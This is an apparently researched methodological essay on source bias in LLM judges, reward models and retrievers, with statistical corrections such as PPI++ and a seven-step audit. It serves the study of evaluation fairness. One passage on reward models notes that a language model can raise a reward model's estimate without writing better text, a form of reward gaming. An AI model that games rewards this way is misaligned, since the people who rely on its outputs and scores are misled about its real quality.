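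The conflict may arise partly because average agreement without a name was generally above 90%, so a name could lower it much more than raise it. The models were also rating agreement rather than quality. DeepSeek's model gave 50% to an unattributed statement supporting Taiwan's independence, but 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author, on the grounds that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. Its agreement also fell by 6 points on average for statements attributed to "a person from China". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assess whether a statement fits the views expected of its author. A name can therefore change what a judge assesses, as well as how favourable its rating is.

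Popov changed only the file name, for instance from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Three judges scored four texts that Popov had written without AI help, 152 times under each of six names. Compared with rival companies' names, the name of the judge's own company changed the average score by −0.04 points out of 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon.

The small average effect of Claude's name on its own scoring combines large effects in opposite directions. Seeing its name raised Claude's score for a sample exam answer by 0.75 points and lowered its score for a book extract by 0.56. The reported standard error of 0.02 describes how precisely the study measured the effect on these four texts. If the four are treated as a sample of texts in general, the standard error is about 0.30, so the study can't show whether Claude's name would raise or lower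 its score for a fifth text. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the text. Claude's name raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the answer and its file name were in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened the answer as an uploaded file.

None of these results shows how a judge treats its own model's text when no author is named. Popov's second experiment measured both effects in the same judges:

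| Judge | Own text, no author named | Own name instead of a rival's, on own text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's preference for its own text hardly depends on the name, and showing Claude's name does not raise the low scores it gives its own work. Similarly, when Ansari and colleagues added every model's name to the answers in the medical study, the average gain for a judge's own model fell only from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding names is a sensible precaution against label effects, but it would have removed almost none of the own-model preference in that study.

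Name and style are both present when a model reviews its own work within a conversation, as coding agents often do. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models in this position resist corrections. Models from four families saw a draft, written by themselves or by another model, and a fix that a program had already confirmed was an improvement. The study detected no difference between how models treated fixes to their own drafts and fixes to another model's, though Żatuchin notes that it couldn't exclude effects smaller than 13 percentage points.

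## Reward models: what their numbers mean across sources

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to score an answer to a prompt with a single number. They use these scores to pick the best of several drafts and to train other models, which learn to write answers that score highly. If a reward model favours one source, the models trained with it may write more like that source.

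### Learning from choices

The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a person or an LLM judge choosing the better one. The reward model learns to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. This works like the Rasch model, with a second text in place of the criterion:

P(A beats B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores, or rewards, in logits, so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

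loss = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31.

Both formulas use only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant c to every answer to a prompt therefore changes nothing:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the predicted choices stay the same even when a different constant is added to the scores for each prompt. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 3 and 1, and two answers to another prompt score 0 and −2. The second pair could also score 10 and 8, because the first answer in that pair would still have an 88% predicted chance of being chosen. The scores have no common zero across prompts, so the training choices give no reason to rank an answer that scores 3 above an answer to another prompt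 that scores 0. For a fixed list of items, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes the ambiguity by making the scores sum to zero, but this is only a convention.

If people and models answered different prompts, the gap between their average rewards could come from the prompts. When both answered the same prompts, subtracting the human score from the machine score within each prompt removes any constant added to all scores for that prompt.

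The unit is also less consistent between reward models than the formula implies. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that each pair often has only one recorded choice, and a larger gap in favour of the chosen response always fits a single choice better, so training could in principle push the gaps towards infinity. The smoothness of neural networks helps to prevent this, but the spread of the scores then depends partly on how developers trained the network. As a result, a 2-point gap from one reward model may mean the same as a 5-point gap from another.

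### Four texts and a missing link

The sources can also have separate constants. Suppose two people and two models answer the same prompt, and the training data compare human answers only with human answers and machine answers only with machine answers. H1 beats H2 73% of the time, and M1 beats M2 88% of the time. Both sets of scores below fit these results exactly:

| Answer | Scores A | Scores B |
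|---|---|---|
| H1 (human) | 1 | 1 |
| H2 (human) | 0 | 0 |
| M1 (machine) | 2 | −1 |
| M2 (machine) | 0 | −3 |
| Machine average minus human average | +0.5 | −2.5 |

In A, M1 is the best of the four answers and would beat H1 73% of the time, but in B it would beat H1 only 12% of the time. A million more comparisons within each source wouldn't help to choose between A and B.

One linking pair is enough to identify A. If people compare H1 with M2 and choose H1 in 73 of 100 cases, M2 must be 1 logit below H1, which is true only in A. This pair serves the same purpose as anchor texts in equating. However, the sample of 100 choices limits the link's precision. Even if both within-source win rates were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the machine answers' 0.5-logit lead would run from about 0.06 to 0.94 logits.

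A link also carries over any bias in the choices. If the people who compared H1 with M2 favored machine text by an undeserved 0.5 logits, the true lead is zero. We can use the linking pair to put the sources on one scale, but not to establish that the scale is fair.

Large preference datasets can lack direct comparisons between human and machine answers. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some reward models of their own on 270,000 pairs of answers from the Tulu project, an open effort to train language models. Models wrote all the answers, and GPT-4o chose between them. A reward model trained only on these pairs learns GPT-4o's preferences among machine answers and has no direct evidence about how human answers compare with them.

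A reward model trained only on comparisons between machine answers will still score a human answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the classical theory doesn't apply directly to reward models, because a single network has to score every prompt and answer. The network can't fit a separate score to each text, so it applies what it learned from machine answers to human ones. Suppose GPT-4o tended to choose answers with bulleted lists, and the network learned to add 0.8 logits for a list. If 70% of machine answers and 10% of human answers have lists, the lists alone put machine answers ahead by an average of 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.48 logits. If the two sources were otherwise equal, a gap of that size would correspond to a 62% win rate for the machine.

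Reward models learn such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five that are common in machine text: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It varied them one at a time and found that models' preferences diverged from people's. The features were unevenly distributed between the chosen and rejected answers in training data, which can lead a reward model to rely on them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks to the list.

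The features a reward model learns needn't favour machine text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers averaging 171 words and longer versions averaging 477. When the correct answer was long, an older model from the OpenAssistant project was more likely to prefer it to a wrong one, but several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were less likely to. A wordy source would therefore gain under the older model and lose under these newer ones.

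### A preference learned without any machine text

Search engines show this kind of generalisation more cleanly. A neural retriever scores each passage for relevance to a query, and many retrievers learn to do this from passages that people have marked as relevant. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Each dataset contained human passages and language-model versions meant to keep the same content, so a fair retriever should favour neither.

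The measure compares human and machine passages' shares of the top five places, giving higher places more weight. It runs from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human). The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine passages in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, though not always significantly. Results for the other eight were mixed.

This could reflect other differences between the retrievers, so Huang and colleagues took three that had been trained without relevance labels and trained them further on MS MARCO, a set of labelled search results. These are the averages over the 14 datasets, calculated from the published results:

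| Retriever | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| E5 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 |

The shift was towards machine passages in 34 of the 42 combinations. In the other eight, the retriever had favoured machine passages before the extra training and favoured them less afterwards. MS MARCO dates from 2016, so its passages are very unlikely to include text from modern language models. The retrievers therefore learned a preference between human and machine text even though no one had compared the two when labelling the training data.

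Huang and colleagues attribute this to surface features. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant are more predictable to a language model and use slightly rarer words than the rest, and machine passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. This fits the predictability explanation for LLM judges' preferences, but predictability correlated with retrieval scores at only −0.02 to −0.03, about 0.1% of the variation at most. Stronger evidence comes from the retrievers' internal representations, which encode each passage as a list of numbers. The average change from a human passage to its machine version pointed in much the same direction as the average change from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one.

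Two remedies weakened the preference. The first changed the training, in which a retriever compares relevant passages with bad examples. When the bad examples were passages marked as relevant to other queries, surface features revealed less about which passage was relevant, and the average preference was −0.023, compared with −0.097 under the standard method. Retrieval also became less accurate. The second remedy, which needed no retraining, removed the human-to-machine direction from the representations. On datasets that hadn't been used to estimate the direction, this reduced the preference of five retrievers to between 10% and 67% of its original size.

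Changing the bad examples also changes their difficulty, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that relevance labels may not be the only cause. Relevance is also different from quality, but a reward model learns from labelled contrasts in much the same way, so it could also come to prefer one source over another.

### Reward models on human and machine text

Most direct tests come from research on detecting machine text. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) reports that reward models scored machine text higher than human text. With the OpenAssistant reward model, a random GPT-4 story had a 92.8% chance of outscoring a random human one. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, that is a gap of about two standard deviations. Averaged over stories, news and biomedical writing, the chance was 79.0%. The gap was smaller for biomedical writing, where experts had written the human texts.

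Lee and colleagues' explanation is that developers train language models to score highly on estimated human preference. They compare this to a Go program that trains to win and eventually beats human experts. The analogy works only if the reward is accurate. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a reward model only estimates which text people would prefer, and a language model can raise that estimate without writing better text.

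They then trained the reward model on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, always labelling the ChatGPT answer as better. The average chance that GPT-4 text would outscore human text rose from 79.0% to 90.5%. This was useful for a detector, and it shows how strongly the labels on linking pairs can affect the score gap between sources.

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and two others on academic, news, creative and social media texts. The machine texts came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

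| Reward model | Chance that a machine text outscores a human one |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 73% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 51% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 45% |

All three scored the same texts, so differences in the writing can't explain why the results vary. Random error could explain the 51%, but not a figure below 50%. The first and third reward models give higher scores to different sources, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what people would prefer. Length may be part of the reason. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of .61 between the OpenAssistant model's scores and answer length on another benchmark.

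Liu and colleagues' own detector uses a different kind of reward. Developers can train a model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and recover the implied reward afterwards:

reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model) + a constant for the prompt

Here β sets the scale, and the formula explicitly includes a free constant for each prompt. This reward was higher for machine text 98% of the time with a small Llama model and 76% of the time with Qwen2.5 1.5B. It measures how much training raised a text's probability, so text that resembles a trained model's output will score well.

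Neither detection study had people rate the quality of the texts, and many of the texts were news articles or abstracts rather than the chat answers that reward models usually score. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected both current reward models' scores and independent quality ratings for human and machine answers to the same prompts. The thin evidence available shows that some reward models score machine text much higher than human text, but not how much of the gap is undeserved.

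### A preference for the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text written by their own base model. They collected answers from eight models to 977 prompts. They then ranked the eight answers to each prompt using reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They used ranks because raw rewards from different reward models have different ranges.

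Each group of reward models ranked answers by its own base model, or by a close relative, higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues describe this preference as slight but statistically significant. The preference remained when they separated the reward models by training data, but the data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu pairs, which include answers by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on other data did.

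The answers differed in quality, which Malik and colleagues say was impossible to control for. They argue that this doesn't matter because every reward model ranked the same answers. Comparing the rankings, as in any difference in differences, removes the effect of quality that all the reward models detect equally well, but not of quality that some detect better. On the benchmark's maths questions, the best Qwen-based reward model picked the right answer 71.6% of the time and a similar Llama-based one 61.7%. If Qwen's maths answers were also better, it would be correct for Qwen-based reward models to rank them higher. This probably explains little of the result, since the 977 prompts were general chat. All eight answers came from models, so the study provides no evidence about human text.

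A reward model's value for training also depended on which model's text it scored. A Llama-based reward model scored 72.9 on the benchmark, higher than any Tulu-based one. But when Malik and colleagues used it to train a Tulu model, the Tulu model's average on other tests rose only from 54.1 to 54.5. Most Tulu-based reward models raised it to about 60. One possible cause is that reward models give higher scores to text from their own base model, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

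Fein and colleagues tested more broadly whether reward models are sensitive to language models' styles. For 4,800 answers, they measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with five reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about .1 in absolute value and reached .2 to .4, positive or negative, for particular language models. They interpret this as contamination by style, but text typical of a strong model may also be better text. The calculation also pools answers to 2,400 prompts, and the scores have no common zero across prompts, so some of the correlation could come from differences between prompts. Comparing the two answers to each prompt would avoid this.

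### Which psychometric tests apply

A reward model's output is one unbounded number, whereas a rubric gives several scores with a top and a bottom. This rules out some methods and changes others:

| Method | Is one reward per text enough? |
|---|---|
| Linking two evaluators | Yes, if both scored the same texts |
| Testing population invariance | Yes, with human ratings of texts from both sources |
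| Difference in differences | Yes, with a second evaluator and a common unit |
| Rater model | Yes, in a form for continuous scores |
| DIF analysis | No, unless an outside measure of quality is available for matching |
| Factor models for measurement invariance | No, they need at least four scores per text |

For any method in the table, the analyst should work with differences within prompts. A reward model's overall severity then has no meaning, because the free constants absorb it, but a bonus for one source still has meaning. Because the scores are unbounded, good machine answers also don't all pile up at the top the way they did with the judge of the short stories.

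Score gaps from different reward models need a common unit before they can be compared. Suppose two models agree perfectly about every answer, but the second one's scores are twice as spread out. If machine answers lead by 1 point on the first and 2 on the second, the difference in differences is 1 point, which looks like favouritism. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores within prompts removes this false result, provided that both models are about equally reliable. Using ranks, as Malik and colleagues did, also avoids the problem but discards the size of the gaps.

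For DIF analysis, blind expert ratings could replace the missing rubric total, though errors in the ratings would create some false DIF. For a factor model, several reward models could replace the criteria. But many reward models were trained on overlapping preference data, so they could pass the invariance test because they share a bias. Some reward models score several aspects of an answer separately, which would allow both kinds of analysis, though halo effects could still influence the scores.

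## Correcting comparisons when scoring depends on the source

A judge that favours one source can still be useful. If people label a small sample of the texts, the differences between their labels and the judge's scores show how to correct the scores of the rest. These corrections treat the human labels as the standard, so they can't remove the labellers' own biases.

### Error rates that differ between sources

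Suppose that each text is either good or bad and that the judge passes or fails it. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good texts that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad texts that it fails. If a share θ of the texts is good, then

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose first that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both .85 for every source. Two sources with 60% good texts then both get a pass rate of 57%. If the second source has 70% good texts instead, its pass rate is 64%, so the real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. In general, equal error rates multiply the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. They can shrink a difference but can't create one, and they reverse one only if the judge is worse than a coin toss.

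Unequal error rates, which epidemiologists call differential misclassification, can do both. Here the sources are equally good:

| | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Good texts | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | .85 | .95 |
| Specificity | .85 | .70 |
| Good texts that pass, as a share of all texts | 51% | 57% |
| Bad texts that pass, as a share of all texts | 6% | 12% |
| Pass rate | 57% | 69% |

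The judge reports a 12-point lead for machine text that doesn't exist. Solving the formula for θ recovers the true rates. This correction is known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Human text: (.57 + .85 − 1) / (.85 + .85 − 1) = .42 / .70 = 60%

Machine text: (.69 + .70 − 1) / (.95 + .70 − 1) = .39 / .65 = 60%

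A judge can have different error rates for human and machine texts without reacting to the source. If most good human texts are only just good and most good machine texts are excellent, a fair judge will fail more of the good human ones. The correction works whether or not the judge reacts to the source, as long as it uses separate error rates for each source.

The correction formula fails when a judge gives every text the same verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that look for failures in automated customer transactions, points out that when a judge finds no failures, bounding the true failure rate requires human data. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' creativity study gave every machine story a 5 for overall creativity. If a 5 counts as a pass, the sensitivity is 1, the specificity is 0 and the formula gives 0/0.

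### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem because it doesn't need the error rates. For each source separately, it takes four steps:

1. Have the judge score a large set of texts, and average the scores.
2. Have people label a random sample of other texts from the same source, and have the judge score those too.
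3. For each labelled text, subtract the judge's score from the human label, and average the differences.
4. Add that average to the result of step 1.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 texts from each source, and people label another 200 from each. Among the labelled human texts, people pass 120 and the judge passes 114, so the correction is +3 percentage points and the corrected rate is 57 + 3 = 60%. Among the labelled machine texts, people pass 120 and the judge passes 138, so the correction is −9 points and the corrected rate is 69 − 9 = 60%. The two corrections differ by 12 points, which is the difference in differences between the judge and people. Correcting by source subtracts this difference, measured on the labelled texts, from the judge's gap between the sources.

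The same steps work for scores from 1 to 5, and the result is unbiased relative to the human labels however poor the judge is, but the labelled texts must be a random sample from their source. If people label only the texts that were difficult for the judge, the average difference won't apply to the other texts.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other texts − judge's average on the labelled texts)

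Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. Analysts choose the λ that minimizes the variance, so a judge whose scores are unrelated to the labels gets a weight near zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that for pass/fail labels PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins of error for the gap in the example:

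| Method, applied to each source separately | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±11.8 points |
| PPI | ±8.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.5 points |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the labels alone would, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although they are also direct evidence of how many texts are good.

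### One correction for both sources

Labels are expensive, but pooling them across sources to make a single correction can leave the false gap unchanged or widen it. In the example, the average difference over all 400 labelled texts is −3 points, so basic PPI would put human text at 54% and machine text at 66%, leaving the false gap at 12 points. With a pooled sensitivity of .90 and specificity of .775, a Rogan-Gladen correction gives 51% and 69%, widening the false gap to 18 points because it divides by .675.

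Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark with an answer key, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
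|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, by model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, by model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently certain lead for Qwen. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval did not include the true value. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma may have had a larger lead on those by chance.

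Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each source. A low J makes any correction unstable, and a difference in J between the sources (ΔJ) is a warning against using the same correction for both. In the biology example, J was .09 for Gemma's answers and .38 for Qwen's. But a small ΔJ isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On maths questions, the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

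ΔJ can also miss the kind of bias that matters most here. If the judge's specificity on machine text in the worked example were .75 instead of .70, J would be .70 for both sources and ΔJ would be zero, but the judge would still pass 67% of machine texts and 57% of human ones. A judge that is more lenient with one source passes more of its good texts and more of its bad texts, and these changes can cancel in J. Fiedler's checklist also includes sensitivity and specificity, which are the figures to look at when comparing sources.

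*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the Nature journals, applied the same correction to human and machine reviews. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers were similar, estimated the model's sensitivity (.871) and specificity (.968) from 164 labelled pairs, and applied those estimates to all 65,704 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes constant error rates. If GPT-5.4 recognised similarity more easily between two machine reviews than between two human ones, the correction would leave a false difference in how much human and machine reviewers each overlap among themselves. The constrained maximum likelihood method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses assumed limits on error rates instead of fixed values. To compare sources, those limits would have to hold for each source.

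### Modelling the gap between judge and people

PPI corrects averages but can't correct the score of a single text. The model in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, called Bridge, can. It assumes that a text has a latent score for human raters, in logits, and that the judge's latent score is a distorted version of it:

judge's latent score = β × human latent score + γ × feature

The feature can be any measurable property of the text, such as its length, and there can be several features, each with its own γ. To fit the model, an analyst first finds the probability that the judge gives each possible score, either from the judge's token probabilities or by asking it many times. The analyst then converts those probabilities into a latent score and estimates β and γ with an ordinal regression that predicts the human ratings from the latent score and the features.

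If the feature is the source, coded 0 for human text and 1 for machine text, γ is the judge's bonus for machine text relative to the human raters. Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.8. If the judge's latent score is 2.0 for both a machine text and a human text, the corrected score would be 1.2 for the machine text and 2.0 for the human text. Adding features such as length and formatting would show how much of the bonus those features account for.

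The paper didn't correct for scoring differences between human and machine text, because language models wrote all the answers in its data. It compared six judges with human raters on two benchmarks. On BigGen Bench, where people rated single answers, all six judges scored longer answers lower than people did. On Chatbot Arena, the judges favoured bold text more than people did, and creative or engaging text less. If machine text contains more bold type than human text, judges like these would favour it for that reason alone.

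Even without any features, 20 to 320 human labels were enough to bring the judges' predictions closer to human ratings. However, Bridge assumes that its equation is roughly right. If the judge's bonus is large for weak machine texts and zero for strong ones, a single γ will overcorrect some texts and undercorrect others. PPI's averages don't depend on such an equation. The methods can be combined by using Bridge's corrected scores in PPI instead of the judge's raw ones, as long as the labels used to fit Bridge aren't reused for the final correction. A good Bridge model then makes the estimate more precise, without the risk that a bad one will bias it.

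### Correcting the human labels

These corrections don't remove bias in the labels themselves. Suppose one of two raters is half a point stricter than the other and labels 80% of the machine texts but only 20% of the human ones. The labels will then understate machine text by 0.3 points relative to human text, and the PPI estimate will have the same error.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the many-facet Rasch model to adjust for such differences. Their data came from an OpenAI study in which 15 people rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources: people, 17 versions of language models, and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. By raw average, the best model ranked between the human-written summaries and the copied sentences. After adjustment,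 two models trained on human feedback ranked above the human-written summaries and all the other models.

Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was strict with everything lowered every source alike. Correcting for that should hardly change the ranking, so it would be premature to conclude that strict raters had hidden the models' superiority. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate statistical model to each source, after they could not estimate a version that included the source as a facet. These models' scales are not linked, so differences in estimated quality may come partly from where each scale's zero lies. They call the work a proof of concept. A safer approach is to estimate one severity for each rater across all sources, which requires raters whose work overlaps, and to assign texts to raters at random. This still can't remove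 a preference that all the raters share.

### Limiting a bias without labels

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a method that needs no human labels. The method first measures how much a judge's scores change when something irrelevant changes, such as an answer's formatting. It then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. This guarantees that a change of the kind measured has a probability of at most δ of moving the final scores by more than a tolerance τ.

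The guarantee comes mainly from shrinking the scores, because the theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, and so holds with almost none. The theorem requires τ to be larger than the typical change in scores times √(2/δ). With δ = .01 and τ = 0.5, the typical change must be below about 0.035, so a judge whose scores typically move by 0.35 would need the spread of its scores shrunk to a tenth. The paper gives τ as 0.5 in its main results but 0.05 in its list of settings. On the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, four judges' treated scores still had correlations of 61–99% with the original rankings.

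Shrinking scores toward the centre can make them more stable without making comparisons fairer. If machine text leads by 0.8 points, of which 0.5 is bias, halving every score's distance from the centre leaves a lead of 0.4, of which 0.25 is bias, so bias still accounts for the same share of the lead. The definition also covers a change to only one answer at a time, whereas a preference for a source affects every text from that source. The method could stop an automated system from overreacting to small changes in scores, but it can't replace a correction by source.

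### How many labels, and how often

The number of labels needed depends on how well the judge predicts them. By a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), if the judge scores many more texts than people label, PPI++ reduces the labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. At a correlation of .5, close to what Sunkavalli's judges achieved on the ENEM essays, it saves a quarter of the labels. At .69, the median for judges and medical experts, it saves almost half.

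If a judge gives one source a constant bonus, the correction removes it, so the bonus doesn't reduce how much human labelling the judge can save. Correlation with human scores is therefore the right measure of that saving, though it is a poor test of whether the judge is fair. The analyst should calculate the correlation within each source, because a gap between the sources can raise or lower the overall correlation.

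In the worked example, the squared correlation is .48 for human text and .47 for machine text. These are the labels needed from each source for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level:

| Real gap | Human labels only | With the judge and PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 377 | 198 |
| 5 points | 1,507 | 789 |
| 2 points | about 9,400 | about 4,900 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many labels. If each text takes ten minutes to label, 198 texts from each of two sources take 66 hours, or 132 with a second rater. Comparing two strong sources that are only a couple of points apart therefore takes a lot of labeling, even with a good judge.

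Comparisons are often more precise when people and models respond to the same prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied PPI to score differences between two systems' translations of the same text. On six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, this paired design was generally more precise than treating the systems separately. How much human annotation it saves depends on whether the judge's score differences track people's, so a judge that predicts individual scores well may still save little. They also provide a permutation test for small samples, where the usual normal approximation is doubtful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) narrows the confidence interval of the Rogan-Gladen correction by adaptively choosing which kinds of text to label.

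When a developer updates the judge, the correction has to be estimated again, but the existing human labels can be reused. The new version scores the texts that people have already labelled, which takes only computing time. In Sunkavalli's simulations, anchoring each version to 100 human-scored essays reduced the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average. The error in a single recalibration had a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

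The existing labels don't show how the judge treats a new model's writing, so people have to label a sample of it. At 198 labels per source, comparing human text with five models takes 1,188 labels, and each new model adds 198. Reusing an older model's correction saves that work but assumes that the judge treats both models alike. The differences between models in e-rater's scores make that assumption doubtful.

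### An audit in seven steps

Someone using a judge to compare human and machine text should choose the smallest gap that matters and the correction method before looking at any results, so that they can't pick the estimate they like best.

1. Hide the source. Remove names from the texts, file names and instructions, for the judge as well as the human raters. After the raters have finished scoring, ask them to guess who wrote each text.
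2. Cross evaluators with sources. Give people and models the same prompts, and have the judge and the panel both score texts from every source. Assign texts to raters at random, with enough overlap to estimate each rater's severity.
3. Include anchors whose relative quality is known from something other than the scores, and choose them to resemble the texts under study. Keep a fixed set to re-score whenever the judge changes.
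4. Test the interaction between evaluator and source. Report the judge's gap minus the panel's gap with a confidence interval, and use an ordinal model if many scores are near the top or bottom. Share one correction between sources only if the interval rules out a difference large enough to matter.
5. Check each criterion separately. Look for opposite biases that cancel in the total, and for criteria on which one source always gets the same score.
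6. Correct by source with PPI++, after adjusting the labels for differences in severity between raters. Publish the raw and corrected gaps together, and for pass/fail scores give the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each source.
7. Report what remains assumed, above all that the panel itself favours neither source, and how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the result. If machine text leads by 0.3 points after correction, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, a panel bonus of 0.1 points would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to zero, and a bonus of 0.3 would account for the whole lead.
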